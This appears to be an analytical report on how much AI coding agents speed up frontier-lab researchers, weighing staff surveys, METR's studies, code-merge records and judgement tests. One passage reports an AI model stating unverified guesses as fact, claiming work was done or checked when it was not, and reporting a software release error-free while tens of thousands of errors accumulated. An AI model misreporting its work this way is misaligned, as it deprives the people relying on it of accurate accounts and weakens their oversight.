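One senior engineer told Anthropic in 2025 that AI tools were definitely making junior engineers more productive and bolder in their choice of projects. This is one person's view of their colleagues, and it doesn't show that senior people gained less.

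The small gains in design and planning are more useful evidence, because senior researchers do more of that work. If AI mostly speeds up engineering, someone who spends half the week on engineering should gain less overall than someone who does it all week. But a senior researcher could still gain as much as a junior one from each hour of coding. A survey would have to record both seniority and type of task to separate their effects.

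Anthropic also wrote in April that Mythos Preview was not close to substituting for its research staff, "especially relatively senior ones". But an AI that can't replace senior researchers could still speed them up a lot. For example, it could double a researcher's output even if it couldn't choose a research direction itself.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and 129 academics and PhD students. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months, which means many of them knew well what working without agents was like.

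The sample is not representative of lab staff, or of technical workers generally. METR recruited participants mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR paid roughly 70% of participants an average of $200.

METR asked about value uplift in three ways:

- How many months would people have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
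- How many copies of themselves without AI would their team have to hire to replace them?
- What fraction of the value would they have produced without AI?

The median answers implied an uplift of between 1.4x and 2x. METR designed the first and third questions to give matching results, because if a month's work would have taken two months without AI, one month without AI should have produced half the value. But the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because several people can't share one person's job perfectly, but the answers weren't clearly higher. The respondents were probably giving rough impressions.

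On one question, the median respondent estimated value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. For the first estimate, respondents were recalling roughly the period when METR's early-2025 trial found that AI slowed down experienced programmers. The survey covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But the trial's participants also remembered a speedup that had not happened.

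METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group it studied. METR considered four explanations. Knowing about the trial may have made their answers more accurate, or too sceptical. The staff may also do different work from other people, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, that their answers were more accurate.

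METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of two people's work, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more people's claims and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

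METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this broadly consistent with the reported gains, but weak evidence. Most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer, so even someone who became twice as productive might not pay much to stay that way.

### Why speed answers exceed value answers

The same respondents gave a median speed uplift of 3x. Task substitution can raise speed answers. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project.

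Suppose the dashboard takes four hours with AI and would have taken 60 without it. The researcher spends the other 36 hours of the week on core work, which AI makes 1.5 times as fast, so that work would have taken 54 hours. The 40-hour week would have taken 114 hours without AI, a speed uplift of about 2.9x.

Suppose the dashboard is worth only six hours of the researcher's unaided core work. The week is then worth 54 + 6 = 60 hours of unaided work, a value uplift of 1.5x. The dashboard takes up a tenth of the week but accounts for the entire difference between the two figures.

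Speed can also understate value, because AI might let someone do an important analysis that they could not have done without it. METR recognises this but still expects answers about speed to overstate value overall. It guesses that people in Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, not the tasks they would have done without AI. This criticism applies less to the March 2026 poll, which asked about projects people would have worked on regardless.

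### Greenblatt's objection

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt responded to the April system card, which gave the 4x figure without the wording of the question. Greenblatt thought a serial labour acceleration of 4x was very unlikely. If it were true, Greenblatt would have expected AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

Greenblatt's own guess was about 1.55x for the company as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering alone. Greenblatt called these guesses imprecise, had low confidence in them, and based them partly on conversations with Anthropic employees and on using the model. Greenblatt also believed employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than 4x.

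Staff can honestly report a larger speedup than AI gives them across their whole job. Suppose AI makes 47% of someone's work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The same work then takes 0.53 + (0.47 ÷ 4) = 0.65 times as long, an uplift of about 1.55x. Someone who thinks mainly about the work that AI has sped up would answer 4x.

A commenter on Redwood Research's post had noticed that people who had just started using a major new model thought about the tasks that used to take up a lot of their time, and not yet about the tasks that were now holding them up. The commenter also argued that a company can't move faster than its slowest essential step, however much individual employees gain. Another commenter agreed but doubted that this was the main reason for the lower company-wide figure. Companies can move people and money to whatever is slowing them down.

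Greenblatt distinguishes working faster from having more workers. A lab with four times as many staff would gain much less than a lab whose staff worked four times as fast. METR's question about copies is closer to the case of more staff, so someone who answers "four copies" may gain less than someone who works four times as fast.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure than the company's surveys. In a podcast released in February 2026, he estimated that coding models gave a "total factor speed up" of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the pace of research, Greenblatt's rough formula would convert his figure to a serial labour acceleration of 1.3x to 1.4x. Greenblatt's estimate for Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was about 1.3x. Staff surveys from around that time had medians of 2x, so individual answers were already well above company-wide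 estimates before the 4x poll.

METR and Greenblatt would both rather ask well-informed people than a representative sample. METR suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, while Greenblatt would ask employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting. Either approach should reduce confusion about the question, but managers may know little about how long individual tasks take.

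### How much lower than 4x?

Anthropic later published more detail about the poll in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Greenblatt welcomed. In its article on AI building itself, Anthropic then said it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower" than 4x. Anthropic noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant, and that METR had found that programmers can overestimate their gains. It still found the overall claim plausible, and thought a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times as fast as they could without AI.

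Some of Anthropic's other evidence suggests that staff tend to overestimate AI's contributions at first. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic mainly investigated positive claims, so it was less likely to find contributions that staff had underrated.

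A separate survey of 18 people suggests the same conclusion. One respondent thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

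Programmers in METR's early-2025 trial believed their uplift was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4x by that factor gives a rough corrected figure of 2.7x.

We could further correct for task substitution using METR's survey, in which the median speed uplift was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median value uplift. Dividing 2.7x by that ratio would give 1.3x to 1.8x. This correction may be too large, because the wording of Anthropic's question already excluded some task substitution, or too small if METR's value answers are themselves too high.

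So value uplift for Anthropic's research staff in March 2026 could plausibly have been from 1.3x to 2.7x. By the cut-offs used here, that range includes both small and large gains. It also describes a mixed group of staff. Both corrections come from people outside frontier labs, and one is based on AI tools from early 2025.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar work

If people misjudge their gains more on familiar work than on unfamiliar work, or the reverse, self-reports will misrepresent how the gains vary with expertise. The best evidence about such errors comes from METR's trial, where programmers overestimated their gains while working on their own projects. They gave no estimates for unfamiliar projects, so the trial can't show whether they would have been more or less accurate there.

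Anthropic has suggested that its staff may have avoided the slowdown seen in METR's trial by choosing carefully what to give to AI and keeping work that needed a lot of context for themselves. One employee said that familiar work was often faster to do without AI. But the programmers in METR's trial were also free to work without AI, and they still used it when it slowed them down.

Estimates of uplift are probably less accurate for unfamiliar work. A maintainer who has fixed dozens of similar bugs can estimate fairly well how long the next one would take by hand, but a newcomer has to guess how long it would take to learn the code. Suppose a job takes 3.3 hours with AI and would have taken 10 without it. Someone who thinks it would have taken 20 hours will report an uplift of 6x instead of 3x. People could also underestimate the uplift, because they often fail to foresee the difficulties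 in an unfamiliar job.

Newcomers can also overstate their gains because they review AI output less reliably. A security engineer at Anthropic described a clever but dangerous solution from Claude that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

Such mistakes still occurred in 2026. Anthropic examined a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in another 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case, an employee asked Claude to monitor a software release, and Claude reported no sign of errors while tens of thousands accumulated under a different name. During the later review, the employee repeatedly exposed mistakes in Claude's account by questioning it. Someone who knew the system less well might not have questioned it.

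On familiar work, the true uplift is close to 1x, so even a moderate overestimate can make a loss look like a gain, as it did in METR's trial. On unfamiliar work, the overestimate may be larger, but a real gain is more likely. If so, senior researchers' own accounts would be fairly good evidence that AI helps them in unfamiliar code and poor evidence that it helps them in their own. Their accounts would also exaggerate how much more it helps in unfamiliar code.

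## What do lab code records imply?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as much code per day into their shared codebase as in 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, this increase implies an overall speedup of about 2.8x, though the true figure could be 2x or less if the newer code is wordier and less useful. For a senior researcher who spent only a fifth of the week coding, the same increase implies a speedup of about 1.5x.

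Code records show what people produced, whereas staff surveys rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. But the records don't show how useful the code was, and research involves much more than code.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic published the figure in June 2026. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, but it still calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity over quality.

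In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Redwood Research's earlier *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50% of merged lines, and probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts are included. Anthropic's figure excludes such scripts. It is also conservative because the company can't identify all of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining code comes from other automatic tools.

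The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. An engineer could have Claude write every line and still take as long as before, if instructing and correcting it used up the time saved. Writing code is also only part of research.

Counting pull requests instead of lines of code gives a smaller increase. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported a 67% rise in pull requests merged per engineer per day as staff adopted its coding agent. Lines per person had risen 2.5-fold by about then. If both figures start from the same baseline, the average pull request had grown by half. Engineers may have been making bigger changes, or Claude may have been writing more lines for the same job.

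More recent counts are far higher but harder to interpret. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* that Anthropic averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. These are totals for the whole company, and a change can be a single line. Agents can also submit changes continuously, so part of the rise may come from them splitting work into smaller pieces.

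Changes in staff could also affect output per person. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that a smaller share of the company's hiring has been for junior technical positions. If senior engineers merge more code than junior ones, the average would rise even if nobody worked faster. But they also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Changes in staff can't explain that rise, though these employees were also getting to know the codebase better.

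Anthropic describes the eightfold rise as what the "typical engineer" achieved, but Kwa notes that it is an average across contributors, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. If nine engineers out of ten merged 4 times as much code as before and the tenth merged 44 times as much, the average rise would still be eightfold. None of these figures separates senior from junior staff, or researchers from people who build products.

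### From code to research

In July 2026, Kwa published a model that converts the eightfold rise into an uplift for researchers. It divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The two combine by a rule that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

value of research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI. When β is one half, this is the square-root rule from the earlier example of documents and code changes.

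If AI multiplies the amount of code by 8 and leaves the amount of other work unchanged, the value of the research rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked, which gives 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before AI and that people divide their time to get the most research done. It also assumes that AI helps only with coding, which lowers the estimate. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22x.

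### When code can replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas rule assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Specifically, it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. This elasticity measures how easily one thing can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because a second left shoe is useless without a right one, and high for butter and margarine, because margarine can replace butter in most uses.

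Nobody knows the elasticity between code and the rest of AI research, so Kwa tries a range of values. The general model has two equations, in which U is the researcher's uplift, g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, σ is the elasticity and M is the increase in code:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

The first equation gives the uplift for a known coding speedup. Anthropic has published the increase in code but not the coding speedup, so Kwa uses the second equation to find the speedup that would produce 8 times as much code. The table shows the results for a 40-hour week that included 20 hours of coding before AI.

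| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed | Hours of coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 1.4 | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 7 | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 20 | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 33 | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 38 | 3.07x |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding. If AI made coding 23 times as fast, they would produce 8 times as much code while cutting their coding time from 20 hours a week to 7, which would leave 13 more hours for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend nearly the whole week coding, and a speedup of about 5x is enough to produce the same amount. The overall uplift is similar in both cases because the larger speedup applies to a smaller part of the week.

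The records also rule out an elasticity of zero, which would mean that researchers want code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time and they spent the whole week on other work, they could only double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa thinks elasticities below 0.5 are implausible too, because they would require coding speedups of more than 23x and leave researchers coding for less than 17% of their time.

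The uplift varies this little with elasticity only because the increase in code output is close to eightfold. Kwa shows that small changes in elasticity have no effect when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, and their effect grows as output moves away from that number. If the twelvefold rise in merged changes between May and September meant 12 times as many lines per engineer, on top of the earlier eightfold rise, engineers would be merging 96 times as much code as in 2024. The same equations would then give an uplift of 3.8x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 25x at an elasticity of 2. The newer figures are therefore much less informative about uplift than the June one, even apart from doubts about what they measure.

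### Code that has to be right

AI probably speeds up some code more than other code. An engineer can let an agent build a throwaway chart without reading the code, but might check every line of a change to a big training run. In a second version of the model, Kwa separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of that on low-stakes code. If AI made low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, it would make high-stakes code only 3 times as fast to write.

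In this version, the two kinds of code also can't easily replace each other, so more charts don't make up for an unfinished training program. Much of the eightfold increase is then low-stakes code, which adds less to the research.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
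| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

The uplift is lowest when most code was low-stakes to begin with, because a moderate speedup on that code is then enough to explain the eightfold rise, which implies only a small speedup on high-stakes code. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. Varying the assumption about how well one kind of code can replace the other moves the estimate by up to 11% in the top row and 17% in the bottom row.

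Kwa guessed the cube root without measurements to support it. It is still relevant to how speedup varies with expertise, because senior researchers may do a disproportionate share of high-stakes coding. If they do, the speedups of 2.1x to 3.6x would be a better guide to their gains than the average across all code.

### Is it eight times as much useful code?

AI can use more lines than a person would for the same job. METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned whether each task allowed AI, gives a rough measure of this. Ten of the programmers finished tasks of both kinds, and they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 times as much code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much. With that figure, the version of the model with high-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

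Kwa calls the 1.83 figure "sketchy" and doubts that wordiness could exaggerate the increase by more than about a factor of two. The figure also comes from much older AI. By late 2025, AI already wrote most of the code, and output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then more than tripled in two quarters, even though newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But people who get far more code from AI have less time to read it, and unread code could become bloated.

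Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a web page for watching agents during long runs. They wouldn't have written either by hand. Anthropic's experience with merging code also suggests this. Rojas reports that the company calls its latent demand for merging practically infinite and says that removing any bottleneck immediately leads to more code. If people only want to make a change once it takes almost no effort, the change probably isn't worth much.

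Kwa argues that such code must still have some value. If a tool takes one hour to build with AI and would take 25 by hand, building it makes sense only if it is worth at least an hour of core work. Each of those 25 hours of hand coding is therefore worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core work. This minimum is very low, and it holds only if people choose sensibly what to build.

Writing code with AI can be more fun than writing it by hand, so researchers may spend more time on it than the research needs. The model would then overestimate the uplift, because it treats the time people choose to spend coding as evidence of how valuable the code is. Suppose a researcher used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and now codes for 30 because it is enjoyable. The researcher produces 8 times as much code but does only half as much other work. By the square-root rule, the true uplift is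 √(8 × 0.5) = 2x, not the model's 2.83x.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on the early-2025 trial, agreed that a 2x uplift for researchers was plausible, but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush estimated that there is only about 2.5 times as much real code if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Under the simple version of the model, that would be a 1.58x uplift. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about whose code Anthropic had counted.

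Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who have contributed any in the past twelve months. If people who rarely coded stopped, the average would rise even if nobody wrote more code. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have had much effect, but accepts that the uplift for research would be lower if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research. This could matter a lot, because Anthropic's engineers also write code for products, and more product code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

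Overall, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, with about 2.5x as a reasonable central figure. A figure below 2x would require one or more of these problems to be very large and AI to give little help with other work. But moderate problems can also combine to bring the figure below 2x. Rush's correction combines two problems, neither larger than a factor of two, and brings the uplift close to 1.5x.

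### A researcher who codes one day a week

The share of time senior researchers spent coding before AI matters more than any of these corrections. If it was 20%, then 8 times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.2, or about 1.5x. The table shows the uplift from the simple version of the model for four shares of coding time and three views of how much useful code has increased.

| Coding share before AI | 8x as much useful code | 4.4x, allowing for wordiness | 2.5x, Rush's figure |
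|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.52x | 1.34x | 1.20x |
| 30% | 1.87x | 1.56x | 1.32x |
| 50% | 2.83x | 2.09x | 1.58x |
| 70% | 4.29x | 2.81x | 1.90x |

A researcher would have had to spend a third of their time coding to reach the 2x speedup that counts as large here, if all the new code is as useful as the old. With Rush's figure, that share rises to about three-quarters. The illustrative week in the earlier prediction had 70% coding, so it belongs in the bottom row. That much coding might be realistic for a senior researcher who still builds most of their own experiments, but not for one who mainly plans projects and advises colleagues.

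For the researcher who codes 20% of the time, the elasticity again makes little difference. Values from 0.5 to 2 give uplifts of 1.45x to 1.52x. The kind of code matters more. If all the researcher's coding is high-stakes, Kwa's speedups of 2.1x to 3.6x produce an overall uplift of only 1.16x to 1.29x.

The eightfold increase is an average for everyone who contributes code, so it may not apply to senior researchers. People who had nearly stopped coding might increase their output much more than eightfold once agents made it easy to start again. This wouldn't change the result much, because even 20 times as much code would give an uplift of only 1.8x to someone who spent a fifth of their time coding. A modest improvement in the rest of the job would have about the same effect. If AI made the other 80% of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift with 8 times as much code would rise from 1.5x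 to 1.9x.

All of this makes a small gain for senior researchers more likely, but for a different reason than the expertise gradient. In Kwa's model, the researcher who codes one day a week gains little because AI isn't helping with the other four days. The model doesn't include how well the researcher knows the code.

### Time saved in 5,305 sessions

Another way to use records is to estimate how long each piece of work would have taken without AI. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the full context would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent.

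METR measured the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message to an agent. It counted each period once, even if the person was using several agents. On this measure, AI made the assisted work about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person and allowing for day-to-day variation.

The last column of the table estimates the effect on a whole working day. It assumes that everyone works eight hours, or longer if they used Claude Code for longer, and that AI has no effect on the rest of their work.

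| Person | Hours a day using Claude Code | Speedup on assisted work | Speed uplift over the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 11.6x | 11.6x |
| B | 4.1 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 3.9 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 2.0 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 3.0 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.3 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

The median uplift is about 1.9x over the whole day, compared with 3.9x on assisted work alone. The hours are averaged only over days when people used Claude Code. D and G used it on only 11 days in the month, so their gains over the whole month were smaller still.

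Person A ran an average of 2.3 agents at the same time, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Person A writes detailed plans, lets agents work alone, sometimes for three hours or more, and starts other sessions in the meantime. Trials in which people do one task at a time could miss any gains from working this way. But METR can't tell whether running more agents made Person A more productive or mainly led them to take on less valuable work.

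METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. People use AI where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out much of the work it helps with least. Some tasks also weren't worth the time they would have taken by hand, and this task substitution affects staff surveys too. One person looked back at eight changes and thought that about half the time needed to make the changes by hand would have gone into work that person wouldn't have done without AI.

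The judge also seems to overestimate how long work takes without AI. METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 from its staff. The judge's were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, but most were longer. When several staff members estimated how much AI had sped them up over a few days, every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts. That figure is only a soft upper limit because people could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

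The method overestimates speedups partly because METR's staff tend to specialise, so they do their usual tasks faster than the experienced engineer whom the judge imagines. If a specialist is twice as fast as that engineer, an apparent speedup of 4x is really 2x. Someone doing unfamiliar work might be no faster than the imagined engineer, so their figure would need no such correction. The method therefore exaggerates gains most for specialists doing their usual tasks, who gain least according to the gradient.

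### Familiar code at OpenAI

Frontier labs rarely publish their code, but OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged there between April 2025 and June 2026. It focused on 41 core contributors who had permission to change the code directly, out of about 500 contributing accounts.

Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It spread those hours evenly over the days when the contributor recorded work on the change, then added up each person's hours for each day. The share of these days containing work that would take more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

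| Quarter | Days of work examined | At least 12 unaided hours | At least 24 unaided hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% is only two days of work, so the exact size of the increase from that quarter means little. The jump after the end of 2025 is much clearer, and it came at about the same time as Anthropic's code output per person began rising sharply.

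Doing work in an eight-hour day that would take 24 hours without AI is a speed uplift of 3x, and doing 12 hours' worth is 1.5x. By that standard, about 25% of days in the latest quarter reached 1.5x. On the other days, people may have spent much of their time in meetings or reviewing code, so AI could still have made their coding far faster.

Epoch treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the contributors would have built less, or built it more simply, and longer or more complicated changes aren't necessarily more valuable. The three models' estimates are also imprecise. For a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates are double the true figure, a 24-hour day becomes a 12-hour one, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. And if someone worked on a change for three days but recorded it on only one, all the hours would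 be counted on that day. Errors like these could produce some very long days, but they would have to get worse over time to explain the increase.

The Codex contributors are especially relevant to the expertise gradient because they work on code they should know well. Epoch also told the models to base their estimates on an engineer who already knew the codebase and to exclude time spent learning it, so the estimates don't inflate the gain by comparing the contributors with a newcomer. If the estimates are even roughly right, people with AI sometimes produce more in a day on their own project than an expert could by hand. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts can't gain much on familiar code.

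Epoch's figures don't show that the gradient has disappeared, because there are no comparable figures for the same people on unfamiliar projects or for newcomers to this one. AI might, for example, make a core contributor's work 3 times as fast and a newcomer's 10 times as fast. The rise in output over time doesn't show that the gradient has disappeared either. The contributors were presumably getting to know the code better during that time, but AI was also improving, and many more people were contributing by the end. The contributors are also engineers who build a coding agent, so they may be better at using one than most researchers.

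Core contributors may also know their code less well than the maintainers in METR's early-2025 trial knew theirs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of it. If the same is true of Codex, its contributors may be partly new to its code.

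## Does AI help with the judgement that senior researchers supply?

AI helps with research judgement, but much less reliably than it carries out work that someone else has defined. When Anthropic compared its models' suggestions with its researchers' decisions, the suggestions were often better than decisions that had gone badly, but seldom better than decisions that had gone well.

This matters most for senior researchers, because tasks become more open-ended with seniority. If AI speeds up only execution (writing code, running experiments and producing results), people who spend more of their week choosing and interpreting gain less. The table shows how much faster two people could do what used to be a week's work if AI made execution ten times as fast.

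| Share of the week spent on judgement before AI | AI doesn't help with judgement | AI makes judgement 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.7x |
| 60% | 1.6x | 2.3x |

A researcher who spends 60% of the week on judgement would be only 1.7x as fast even if execution were instant. Modest help with judgement would help them more than any further improvement in coding agents.

### Anthropic's next-step test

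Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as tracing repeated crashes in training or explaining a model's low benchmark score. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took the session off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which saw how the session turned out, then judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

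Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the rise.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, and a fairly ordinary alternative can beat a decision that turned out badly. Mythos Preview's score of 64% therefore doesn't mean that it had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic treats the researchers' choices as a baseline for comparing models over time, not as a fair test of AI against people.

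To check whether the judge was biased towards Claude's ideas, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A biased judge would have preferred them at these moments too.

The check doesn't rule out hindsight bias. The judge knew that the detours had gone badly and the strong moves had gone well, but nobody had tried the models' suggestions. The judge could have preferred a model's idea to a detour even if the idea would also have failed, so the models may be worse at the detours than they look. They may be better at the strong moves than they look, because the judge could have rejected an idea that would have worked even better than the known success.

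We can't work out from these figures how often a model would beat a researcher across a whole session, because Anthropic doesn't report how common each kind of moment is. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, and we ignore moments that fit neither description, detours would have to outnumber strong moves by more than two to one for the model to be the better guide overall.

Researchers apparently had little to gain from the suggestions when they were already making strong moves, but they can't know at the time whether they are about to take a detour. Suppose a researcher makes 80 strong moves and takes 20 detours. Always following the model would improve about 13 of the detours and could replace as many as 64 of the strong moves with something no better. The advice is therefore useful mainly to people who can tell when it is right. It may still be worth asking for, since reading a suggestion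 takes a minute or two and a detour can waste a day.

Seniority could increase or reduce the benefit. Senior researchers are probably better at recognising a good suggestion but also take fewer detours, which leaves less for AI to improve. If the second effect is larger, AI adds least for the people with the best judgement. Anthropic did not break down the results by seniority.

The test also covers judgement on a small scale. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of next-step decisions like these. That seems fair for someone who runs their own experiments, but less so for someone who decides what a team should work on next quarter. These results are already old by AI standards, because Anthropic has released several stronger models since April.

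### Carrying out someone else's plan

AI has become far better at reaching goals that people have set. In Anthropic's training-code test, for example, Mythos Preview sped up the code 52x. As Anthropic points out, the possible speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training runs have not become 52 times as fast. The model's large lead over skilled researchers on the same code is more informative than the 52x figure. Outside Anthropic, Kinniment and colleagues found a similar pattern in METR's newer tests from November 2026, where models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks.

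Some of this progress involves judgement too. In Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, and Claude has to find a method as well as carry it out. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded, and changes in what staff ask for can move the rate from month to month, but it is hard to explain such a large rise by those problems alone. Choosing a method used to be a sign of experience at Anthropic, and AI can now often do it.

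OpenAI gives lower estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because their tasks and definitions of success differ.

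Agents are still far from reliable on OpenAI's real work. Naam puts a benchmark-based forecast of AI's time horizon at 26.7 hours for an 80% success rate, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate. That implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. A researcher who hands over a longer task has to expect to check the work, and often to redirect the agent.

Human intervention was also common in OpenAI's earlier data. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of successful 4–8 hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Some may have been trivial, such as granting access to a file. Others presumably required someone to notice that an agent was on the wrong track, which is easier for a person who knows what a good result looks like.

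Difficulty with judgement can't explain all of the failures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Both tasks are execution, so a senior specialist in serving code might gain little from agents even in a week with no planning or management.

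### An open problem with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents did much of the thinking as well as the experiments. The agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with each other and tried again.

The project measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method closes. The gap runs from the weak supervisor's own score to the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

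Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 total hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. Two people would work around a tenth of those hours in a normal week, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have done with equal time. But the agents could keep making progress without a person choosing each experiment.

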